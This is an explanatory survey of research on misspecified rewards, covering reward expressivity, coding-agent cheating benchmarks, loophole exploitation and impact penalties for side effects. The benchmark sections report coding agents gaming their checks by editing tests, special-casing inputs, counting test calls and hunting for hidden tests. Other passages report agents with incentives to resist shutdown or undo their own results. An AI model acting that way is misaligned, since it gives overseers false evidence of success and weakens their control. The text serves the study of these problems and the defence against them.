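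The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. It holds however the environment responds to the agent's actions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training would almost never produce, such as one where a robot solves climate change instead of washing the dishes and so gets a low proxy return and a high true one. A hackable proxy also does not always lead to hacking. In experiments the paper cites, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxies for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to hacking in five.

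The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, meaning all policies within any fixed margin of the best return. It also applies to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. But for a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies don't all behave alike. That proxy may not be the one a designer would get by leaving out the features that look unimportant.

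Limiting the agent's policies can also make it safe to leave a term out of the reward. If the operating system blocks every change to the photo folder, all the policies left to the agent preserve the photos. A term for the photos would add the same amount to every policy's return, so dropping it doesn't change how the policies rank. This works only if the block has no gaps. If the agent can still delete a photo from the command line, some policies lose photos and others don't, so leaving out the term is dangerous again.

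### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A designer who wants to include a limit in the reward may find that no reward expresses it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible return and every other policy earns less. This definition suits tasks with incidental features, since acceptable policies can differ in any way that does not matter to the principal.

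Their smallest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. Writing a two-page report in either metric or imperial units, without mixing them, has the same structure. Suppose the reward for each page depends only on the units used on that page. Let m₁ and i₁ be the rewards for metric and imperial units on page one, and m₂ and i₂ the rewards on page two.

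- The consistent reports earn m₁ + m₂ and i₁ + i₂.
- The mixed reports earn m₁ + i₂ and i₁ + m₂.

The two consistent reports together earn as much as the two mixed ones, so they cannot both earn more than both mixed reports. If the consistent reports tie for the highest return, the mixed reports tie with them. Discounting the second page does not change this, because it reduces m₂ and i₂ by the same factor.

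The designer can solve the problem by adding the units used on page one to the state, so that the reward for page two can depend on whether the units match. But adding everything that might matter later makes the state very large, and Abel and colleagues note that rewards based on an agent's whole history become hard to learn as the history grows.

For a finite environment, their algorithm either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists:

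1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy can expect to visit each state, giving later visits less weight.
2. Do the same for the policies just outside the acceptable set, which differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one action.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to earn the same return, and each policy just outside the set to earn at least ε less.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

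If the largest possible ε is above zero, the algorithm returns the rewards that achieve it. Otherwise it reports that no reward expresses the task. For the two-page report, adding the requirements for the two mixed versions gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm reports failure.

The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it needs a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. Tasks that no reward can express also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible tasks in nearly every condition they tried. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less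 alike.

A designer can avoid the problem by choosing one acceptable policy and rewarding only that. For any deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it the best, except that policies differing only in states the agent never reaches may do equally well. But this makes every incidental feature of the chosen policy a requirement. If that policy clears the downloads folder before the old installers, an agent that clears the installers first loses reward, even though the user never cared about the order.

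### Caps, gambles and ways back

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies, including bad ones, as the principal would. They choose it because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy. They prove that a single Markov reward can meet this standard for several objectives only if the principal ranks policies by a sum of the objectives with fixed weights.

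A reward can express a cap only in special cases, such as when every policy meets the cap. It generally can't express "free as much space as possible, but keep expected photo losses below this level". It can't express a strict ranking of objectives either. With a finite set of policies, a large enough penalty can still select the policy that the ranking puts first, but it might put the others in the wrong order.

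Caution about risk is also difficult to express in a reward. A principal might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference with a utility function in which each extra unit of gain adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can match such a function of the agent's total return across every possible sequence of events. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and the reward for a single step does not reflect that amount.

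Other limits concern what the agent could do, not what it does. Skalse and Abate call tasks with such limits modal, and give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. In any one environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward for this task by listing all the states from which the agent can return, but no ordinary reward works in every environment. For example, if a user asks an agent to keep deleted files recoverable, emptying the bin breaks the limit on a laptop without backups but may be harmless on one with backups.

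These results matter more for limits on how an agent reaches a goal than for the goal itself. If the user wants 20 GB free by a deadline, the designer can check the disk at the deadline. A limit on the method may concern a single action, a sequence of actions, a probability or a lost opportunity, and each of these needs different treatment.

| Limit on the method | Can one Markov reward express it? | What the designer can do |
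|---|---|---|
| Do not delete photos | Only as a price for each deletion | Block the deletions |
| Open a private file at most once | Only if the state records earlier openings | Add a counter to the state |
| Keep expected photo losses below a cap | Not in general | Optimise under a separate constraint |
| Keep every deleted file recoverable | Only for a known environment | Check whether recovery is possible before acting |

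Reinforcement learning can handle some tasks that Markov rewards can't express. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for caps, rankings, risk aversion and some modal tasks.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Developers who train or grade coding agents often score them with automated tests. These tests check a limited number of cases, so they leave out most of what the specification requires. It is usually hard to tell whether an agent has exploited this omission, since a correct program would also pass.

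In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by altering tests so that no correct program could pass. They made two versions of each of 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 where the specification implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. For the bug-fixing tasks, they discarded any alteration that either the original fix or the unrepaired program could pass.

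The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to change any, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the specification or tampering with the tests, so its pass rate was also its cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug-fixing tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some agents edited the tests or wrote an exception for the tested input. Others wrote programs that counted how often a test had called them, so that they could give two different answers to the same input. In one case, GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text.

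How often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt said only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. When the prompt told it to stop at a flawed test and not to shape the code around it, the rate was 1%. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the stricter prompt. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. The loosest prompt asked agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. An agent that cheated under that prompt broke one instruction to satisfy the other, so its behaviour is weaker evidence that it disregarded the principal's terms.

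Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but also made agents worse at the ordinary tasks. Letting agents stop and flag a task for human attention reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This option works like the bail-out that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested.

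Newer models still cheat on these puzzles, though at very different rates. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the LiveCodeBench part in November 2026 with three of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All the passes were on one-off tasks. Adding a one-sentence instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced Sonnet's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1, and Sonnet still solved about as many ordinary tasks. The set-up differed from the original, so the figures do not show whether models have improved since 2025.

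Both studies measure what agents do when they cannot pass honestly, whereas *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two AI judges classed between 21% and 76% of each agent's runs as reward hacking, across six agents. Adding a rule about validation to the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62% to 38%, but the Claude Opus agent's rate only from 79% to 73%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The models and tasks differ, so no single figure can describe how often agents cheat.

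### Passing a test and doing the task

These cases depend on the difference between evidence of success and success itself. Passing a test is evidence that a program works, because working programs usually pass and broken ones usually fail. The task itself is to write a program that meets the specification. An agent that changes the program only to pass the test produces the evidence without doing the task. The laptop's storage display is the same kind of evidence.

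Tailoring programs to the tests can make a pass weaker evidence that a program works. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 70 work, and the tests wrongly accept one in ten of the other 30. Then 73 programs pass, and about 96% of those work. If the agent instead tailors 20 of the faulty programs to the tests, 91 pass (the 70, the 20, and one of the remaining ten). The score rises by 18 points, but still only 70 programs work, about 77% of those that pass.

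*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests can overstate success. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones.

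The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one extreme case, an agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking. An agent that tries honestly to build a database may still fail to make the parts work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is as consistent with this kind of failure as with cheating. Whatever the cause of the gap, a principal who relies on the visible tests will overestimate how much of the task is done.

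Sometimes the evidence is sound but the method is not what the principal wanted. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that on hard problems, frontier coding models tend to look for an existing answer instead of working one out. They search the project's history first, and if the answer can't be recovered there, they search installed packages and caches for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. A copied repair may meet the specification, and a maintainer who just wants the bug fixed may have no complaint. But a researcher who wants to measure the model's ability learns little from it, because for the researcher, as for an examiner, working without the answer is part of the task.

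Sometimes passing a test is the task itself. If an upload form rejects a document and the user asks an agent to make it pass the form's checks, an agent that aims to pass them is not mistaking evidence of success for success. It must still respect side constraints, such as not inventing a tax number. We can tell whether a test is the task or only evidence that the task was done by asking the removal question from the golf case: would the principal consider the job done if the test passed and nothing else were true?

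Training tends to blur the distinction, because an agent rewarded for passing can improve its score by studying the scorer as well as the task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how a scorer worked.

### Loopholes in public rules

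Laws and contracts also use measurable conditions to stand in for broader purposes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to exploit differences between the two. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated environments. Of these, 32 are based on real rules whose loopholes the authorities or companies later closed, 20 contain loopholes researchers planted, and 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds.

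In each environment, the model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. A second language model, acting as a simulator, turns the plan into actions and calculates a score, which is the training reward. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch to the rules, and later plans that violate the patch earn nothing. For the historical environments, the researchers removed the real amendments and then checked whether the model's plans exploited the gaps those amendments had closed.

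In one environment, a traveller buying airline tickets earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The trained model recommended "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger books a cheaper trip to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. It also advised keeping frequent flyer accounts separate from such bookings and carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final destination. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in that environment.

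Across the historical environments, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the patched loopholes, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a real amendment. Four other models trained the same way rediscovered between 46% and 52%. The models had the scoring criteria for their plans but no instruction to look for loopholes.

Training accounts for only part of the headline figure, because drawing many plans from the untrained model and keeping the best already recovered 53.75%. On the invented worlds, this method recovered 60.6%, while reinforcement learning recovered 52.1%. The historical loopholes are also public, so a model may have been trained on descriptions of them before the experiment. The invented worlds reduce that problem, but their loopholes came from the researchers, not from real legislation.

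The simulator and the judge that matched strategies to amendments were language models too. The judge agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measurement of real-world damage.

In one experiment, the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. A likely reason is that a penalty applies only to outcomes the designer has listed. A loophole avoids those outcomes, and increasing the penalty doesn't affect an agent that never causes them.

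Patching the rules did not stop the model from exploiting them either. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, the model kept finding loopholes to the end, though the highest scores mostly came early. Many patches restricted only the particular behaviour that had earned points and left the underlying mechanism in place, so later plans followed the new wording and still exploited the same gap.

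The airline case also differs from cheating on a test. A traveller who leaves at the connection really has reached their destination and saved money, so the agent has done what the traveller asked. The objection comes from the airline, whose pricing rules the plan gets around. A better measure of the traveller's success would not remove that objection, because the constraint protects the airline rather than the traveller.

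## Impact penalties and side effects

Like the penalties in SocioHack, a penalty for deleting photos covers only what somebody has listed. It does not protect the tax records, the address book or a second user's files. An impact penalty is meant to make the list unnecessary by penalizing change in general, which gives the agent a reason to leave the tax records alone even if nobody thought of them.

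Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who developed several such penalties, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that only unnecessary changes count as side effects. On this narrower definition, damage that no method can avoid is not a side effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a vase, which an agent can walk around, with an omelette, which it cannot make without breaking eggs. A strict constraint against irreversible change would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette. A penalty can protect the vase and still permit the omelette, because the agent loses little by walking around the vase but would fail the whole task if it spared the eggs.

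### Baseline, deviation and weight

Lindner and colleagues write the general form as

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

Here R_spec is the reward the designer specified, s_t is the actual state at step t, and b_t is the baseline state that the penalty compares with s_t. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states. The weight λ sets how much reward the agent should give up to reduce that distance by one unit.

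The obvious measure counts differences, such as the number of files that have changed. By that count, renaming 1,000 photos is a thousand times worse than deleting one. Most researchers have measured lost options instead. They start from reachability:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y. If γ is 0.99, a state that the agent can restore in ten steps has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state it can never restore has a reachability of 0.

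A simple penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Once the agent has broken an egg to make an omelette, setting fire to the kitchen adds no further penalty.

Krakovna's team therefore proposed relative reachability, the average loss of reachability over all states:

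d_RR = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room allows ten arrangements, and the agent could still reach all of them after doing nothing. Pushing a box against a wall leaves eight reachable, and pushing it into a corner leaves one. Without discounting, relative reachability is 0.2 for the wall and 0.9 for the corner. If neither push lets the agent restore the original arrangement, the simple penalty is 1 for both.

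### Keeping other goals attainable

A second measure, attainable utility preservation, uses goals instead of states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) notes that designers often correct a reward after seeing what it produces, which is too late if the agent has already broken equipment that the corrected task requires. The agent should therefore remain able to score well under other reward functions, which the paper calls auxiliary rewards. These don't have to include the correct reward, and the designer can even generate them at random.

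Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

There are n auxiliary rewards, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to earn under auxiliary reward i if it takes action a in state s.

For example, suppose there are two auxiliary rewards. If the agent waits, it could still earn 8 under the first and 5 under the second. If it pushes a box into a corner, it could earn 2 and 5. The changes are 6 and 0, so the mean change is 3. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty for pushing the box is 1.5, so the agent prefers a detour that reduces its task reward by 1 and leaves both values unchanged. With a weight of 0.2, the penalty is 0.6, so the agent pushes the box. The agent prefers the detour whenever the weight is above one third.

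The choice of auxiliary rewards matters as much as the weight. Adding two rewards unrelated to the box would halve the mean change to 1.5. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty would then be 0.75, and the agent would push the box into the corner after all. The 2019 version of the formula instead divides the total change by the total value available if the agent does nothing, which here gives 6/13, or about 0.46. A weight of 0.5 then produces a penalty of 0.23, so designers cannot carry a weight from one version to the other.

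Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown, even though few people would mind an agent becoming better able to serve them. If the designers are about to switch an agent off, it can earn nothing more under any auxiliary reward. Avoiding the shutdown therefore raises nearly all of its auxiliary values, so a penalty must cover gains to discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty also discourages improvements that people want.

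A third method pays a bonus instead of making a deduction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Each possible future task i is to reach some goal state, and F(i) is its probability. In a world without chance events, the bonus when the current task ends is

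r_aux = β · Σ F(i) · γ^max(n_i, n′_i)

where β is the weight, n_i is the number of steps to goal i from the actual state, and n′_i is the number from the baseline state. Suppose a future task is to put flowers in a vase, which would take three steps from the baseline, and γ is 0.9. Before weighting, that task contributes 0.73 if the agent can still do it in three steps, and nothing if the agent has broken the vase. If somebody else was going to break the vase anyway, n′_i is infinite and the agent gains nothing by saving it. The paper shows that this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability when events are predictable.

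### Three baselines and their failures

The baseline determines which changes count against the agent. Researchers have mainly compared three baselines, and each gives the agent a reason to do something its designer would not want.

| Baseline | The penalty compares the present with | Resulting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interference: the agent stops changes made by others |
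| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent undoes its own result after earning the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Delay: the penalty misses effects that appear later |

The 2018 paper illustrates the first failure with a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it, which is irreversible. Under a starting-state baseline, the agent loses reward when the sushi disappears, whoever is responsible, so it takes the dish off the belt. In the laptop example, the same baseline would give the agent a reason to stop the user from deleting files while the agent worked.

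In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues defined interference as departing from the default course of action for a purpose other than the task. By their test, an agent has an incentive to interfere if it can earn more by departing from the default when the task reward is set to zero. In their smallest example, the world changes irreversibly from an old state to a new one unless the agent prevents it. Under a future-task bonus without a baseline, the agent gains by preventing the change if F(old) > (1 − γ) · F(new). With γ at 0.99, it would let the change happen only if tasks in the new state were at least 100 times as likely as tasks in the old one.

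An inaction baseline solves this problem, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But when the task is to prevent something, this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its work. In another test world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks and the penalty ends. A laptop agent could likewise free 20 GB, earn its reward and fill the disk again.

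The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by penalizing each action only once, when the agent takes it, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact just after the drop. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing more, so the penalty is zero. Designers can correct this with rollouts, which simulate what would follow the action and what would follow doing nothing, so that the penalty can compare the two. Lindner and colleagues object that the usual rollout assumes the agent then stops acting. The simulation might include an agent's jump but none of the movements it would make to land safely.

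Two of the baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, give the example of a driving agent that compares each action with having just stopped acting. The least disruptive choice by that standard may be to let go of the wheel. The 2018 paper describes a less obvious failure on a winding road. At every moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash that spills the coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

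Chance events make the comparison even harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor will come in and knock over a vase. When this would happen, the agent should not obstruct the visitor, and when it would not, the agent should not break the vase itself. Averaging over the two cases gives the wrong answer in both. The designer needs to know what would have happened this time, which they can work out in a simulator but not in a real household.

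In a chaotic environment, small actions can have large consequences, so no single baseline state is reliable. A robot that crosses a field changes the details of next year's weather, and the problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting such consequences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, since walking across a field barely changes the chance of a hurricane, while deliberately steering a storm changes it significantly.

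### When an agent should undo its own work

The principal sometimes wants the agent to offset its own effects. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The principal would want it to close the door, which undoes part of what it has just done.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door after opening it. When the agent opens the door, a rollout predicts that the vase will break, so the agent is penalized then, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. If the measure counts every change, closing the door adds a second penalty, because it saves a vase that was about to break. The inaction baseline handles the door correctly, since the vase would be intact if the agent had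 never acted.

Lindner's team separates effects the agent may reverse from those it must preserve by asking how each effect relates to the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent may close it again. The intact vase in the conveyor-belt case is a consequence of completing the task, and often the reason somebody set the task, so the agent must leave it intact. On the laptop, an agent that pauses a backup program to free a locked file should restart it afterwards, but should not refill the disk.

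Neither inaction baseline distinguishes between the two kinds of offsetting, since the plain baseline permits both and the stepwise baseline discourages both. In 2020 Krakovna's team reversed its earlier preference for the stepwise baseline and recommended the plain one, relying on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing its result. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the vase is intact, not just once for moving it.

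Lindner and colleagues find three faults with this solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the harm that comes with the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, because reward builds up along the way. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the task and protecting whatever follows from reaching the goal, while leaving the agent free to reverse everything else. That would cover the vase and the door. But somebody has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

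### The narrow range of useful weights

A designer who has chosen a baseline and a measure must still choose a weight for the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that this weight loosely expresses how strongly the designer suspects that the reward is wrong. They advise starting with a high weight, at which the agent does too little, and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

That search can skip the good values. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 2. The agent can either push a box into a corner on the way, with a mean change of 3, or take a detour that lowers its reward by 1 and moves the box slightly, with a mean change of 1.

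- Pushing the box into the corner gives 2 − 3λ.
- Taking the detour gives 1 − λ.
- Doing nothing gives 0.

The agent takes the detour only if the weight is between 0.5 and 1. A designer who starts at 2 and lowers the weight in steps of 0.8 skips this range. The agent does nothing at 2 and 1.2, then pushes the box into the corner at 0.4. Smaller steps would help here, but Lindner and colleagues note that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. In a real deployment, each trial with too low a weight may do the damage the penalty was supposed to prevent.

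### Does the penalty presuppose what it was meant to replace?

The attraction of penalising change in general is that the designer need not say which changes are bad. The central objection is that the designer ends up saying so anyway:

1. Every task requires some changes, and the penalty counts them along with the rest.
2. The designer must set the weight low enough for the task reward to outweigh the required changes.
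3. At that weight, the agent will also accept a harmful change if it helps enough with the task or measures as small.
4. To stop the harmful changes and not the required ones, the designer has to build into the measure which changes matter.
5. That is part of the distinction between essential constraints and incidental features, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Penalizing the intended change along with the side effects does less harm than it may seem. Suppose freeing 20 GB counts as a change of 2 whichever files the agent deletes, and losing the photos adds another 3. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 1 for clearing caches and 2.5 for deleting photos. The intended change contributes 1 to both penalties, so it doesn't affect which method the agent chooses. Nobody has to label the freed space as intended, because the task reward already compensates for that part of the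 penalty. The intended change matters only when the agent decides whether to do the task at all, and after it has collected its reward, when it has an incentive to undo the change (offsetting).

The later steps of the argument are stronger. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 10 kilograms of poison and another releases 30 kilograms of oxygen for the same output. The agent chooses the poison at any positive penalty weight, unless the weight is so high that it shuts the plant. Changing the weight can't make the agent prefer the oxygen, because the penalty measures only mass. The same penalty would discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, a side effect that nearly everyone would welcome.

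*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem in a simulated agent. Its small grid world is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. In the simplest version with a trapped person, the vat stands on the shortest path. Without a penalty for side effects, the agent smashed the vat to save time and so freed the person in 98.7% of runs. With the penalty, it almost always left the vat whole, and it freed the person in 0.3% of runs. When the researchers added a term that rewards the agent for improving the person's situation, the rate rose to 99.8%.

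In that world, breaking the vat counts as a loss, while the person is trapped by default. A penalty on change therefore protects the vat, and only information about what the person needs can make the agent put the person first. Tong's team had to supply that information as a second reward term. Their agent can climb into a vat and get stuck itself, and it estimates how bad that is from its own experience.

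Krakovna largely accepts the objection, and in the AXRP interview she agreed with another researcher, Rohin Shah, that no impact measure can be both useful and independent of human values. Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but they might if it is special in some way, and the agent cannot tell which from the size of the splash. Krakovna suggested that designers could put human preferences into the description of the state or into the weights on different options. She was unsure whether this would be easier than learning human values outright, but thought a separate term for low impact might at least make the reward easier to interpret.

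She replied that a rough measure can still be worth having. She called this "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that the agent can avoid catastrophes such as turning the Earth into paperclips even if it does not do quite what people want. This is because the worst losses destroy many options at once. A measure based on almost any list of future goals would detect the end of most life on Earth, though the list would have to be carefully chosen to detect the difference between two kinds of water.

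The laptop example gives this reply some support. Reachability ranks photos above installers and caches because photos are the hardest to restore, and it does so without any information about sentiment. It handles obsolete log files less well, because nobody can recreate them even though they are unwanted. If each file counts equally, deleting 1,000 logs counts as far worse than deleting one photo.

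Some side constraints also have little to do with lost options. A penalty that counts only losses would be small for the unauthorised cloud plan, and reading someone's private messages may change nothing on the disk. A general penalty can serve as a backstop against irreversible losses, but on its own it does not enforce permission requirements, protect privacy or help a person whom inaction would harm.

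### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The reply depends on the empirical assumption that a measure with no information about human values will still protect much of what people care about. Researchers first tested this in gridworlds, simulated rooms a few squares across. In the 2018 experiments, an agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner or more slowly by pushing it to the side. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe behaviour, an agent without a penalty scored 0, as did agents with the simple unreachability penalty under every baseline. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. In the sushi world, agents using these two measures scored 0 with a starting-state baseline and nearly 1 with either inaction baseline.

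Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, each with a different behavior to avoid: trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet from reaching someone. An agent without a penalty failed the first three tests. Attainable utility preservation passed all five when it used a stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty for gains as well as losses. Switching to an inaction baseline made it fail the vase test, and penalizing only losses made it disable the off-switch.

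The auxiliary rewards in those tests were random, and in the crate world as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues infer that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. If the goals an agent might pursue were mostly unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of random ones to get something like "do not trap the crate". The penalty's weight still had to stay in range. Reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other opportunity, so at any weight above 1 the agent never reached it.

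In the future-task experiments of 2020, adding a baseline stopped an agent that calculated the bonus exactly from taking the sushi, which it otherwise did in every episode. The agent avoided breaking the vase and trapping the box with or without the baseline. Exact calculation ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which had three boxes. An agent that estimated the bonus with a neural network could handle that puzzle, but it caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without a bonus.

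Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in a world with too many side effects to foresee. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Nearby green patterns, which are often fragile, have no effect on its reward. The benchmark measures side effects as the difference between the green cells at the end and those that would have been there without the agent. Since some levels contain random growth, it compares averages over 1,000 later states instead of two single outcomes. The first agents the researchers trained completed their tasks but did extensive damage.

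In 2020, Turner and colleagues added a penalty based on a single auxiliary reward. They let an agent explore at random, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. Nothing in the procedure referred to green cells. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| SafeLife task | Task reward | Side effects |
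|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, simple levels | Higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 111% of the unpenalised agent's | 39% |

These are the best results for the idea from that period, because the penalty protected something that appeared in neither the reward nor the penalty. The protection was partial, and even in the most favourable task the agent did more than a quarter of the original damage. Turner's team tested the agents on their training levels, and the penalty did not prevent damaging mistakes during training. In a separate sweep of settings, agents with the highest penalty weights stopped moving.

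The team also tried a cruder penalty based on the number of cells that differed from their starting state. On levels without random growth, it sometimes prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation did, though the agent earned less reward. On levels with random growth, where cells change whatever the agent does, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, which shows the weakness of the starting-state baseline on a larger scale.

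### Penalties for language-model agents

An agent that works through a command line or a web browser has too many possible states for anyone to calculate what it could still achieve under each auxiliary reward. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of the penalty but replace those values with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that gives an action a number. The penalty for action a in state s is

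Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an action that the overseers consider better than the default incurs a penalty too.

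The main novelty is that nobody has to guess the weight. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the loss rate the designer will tolerate, and η controls the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a full loss raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. The weight stays the same on average if one action in 20 causes a full loss and the rest are harmless.

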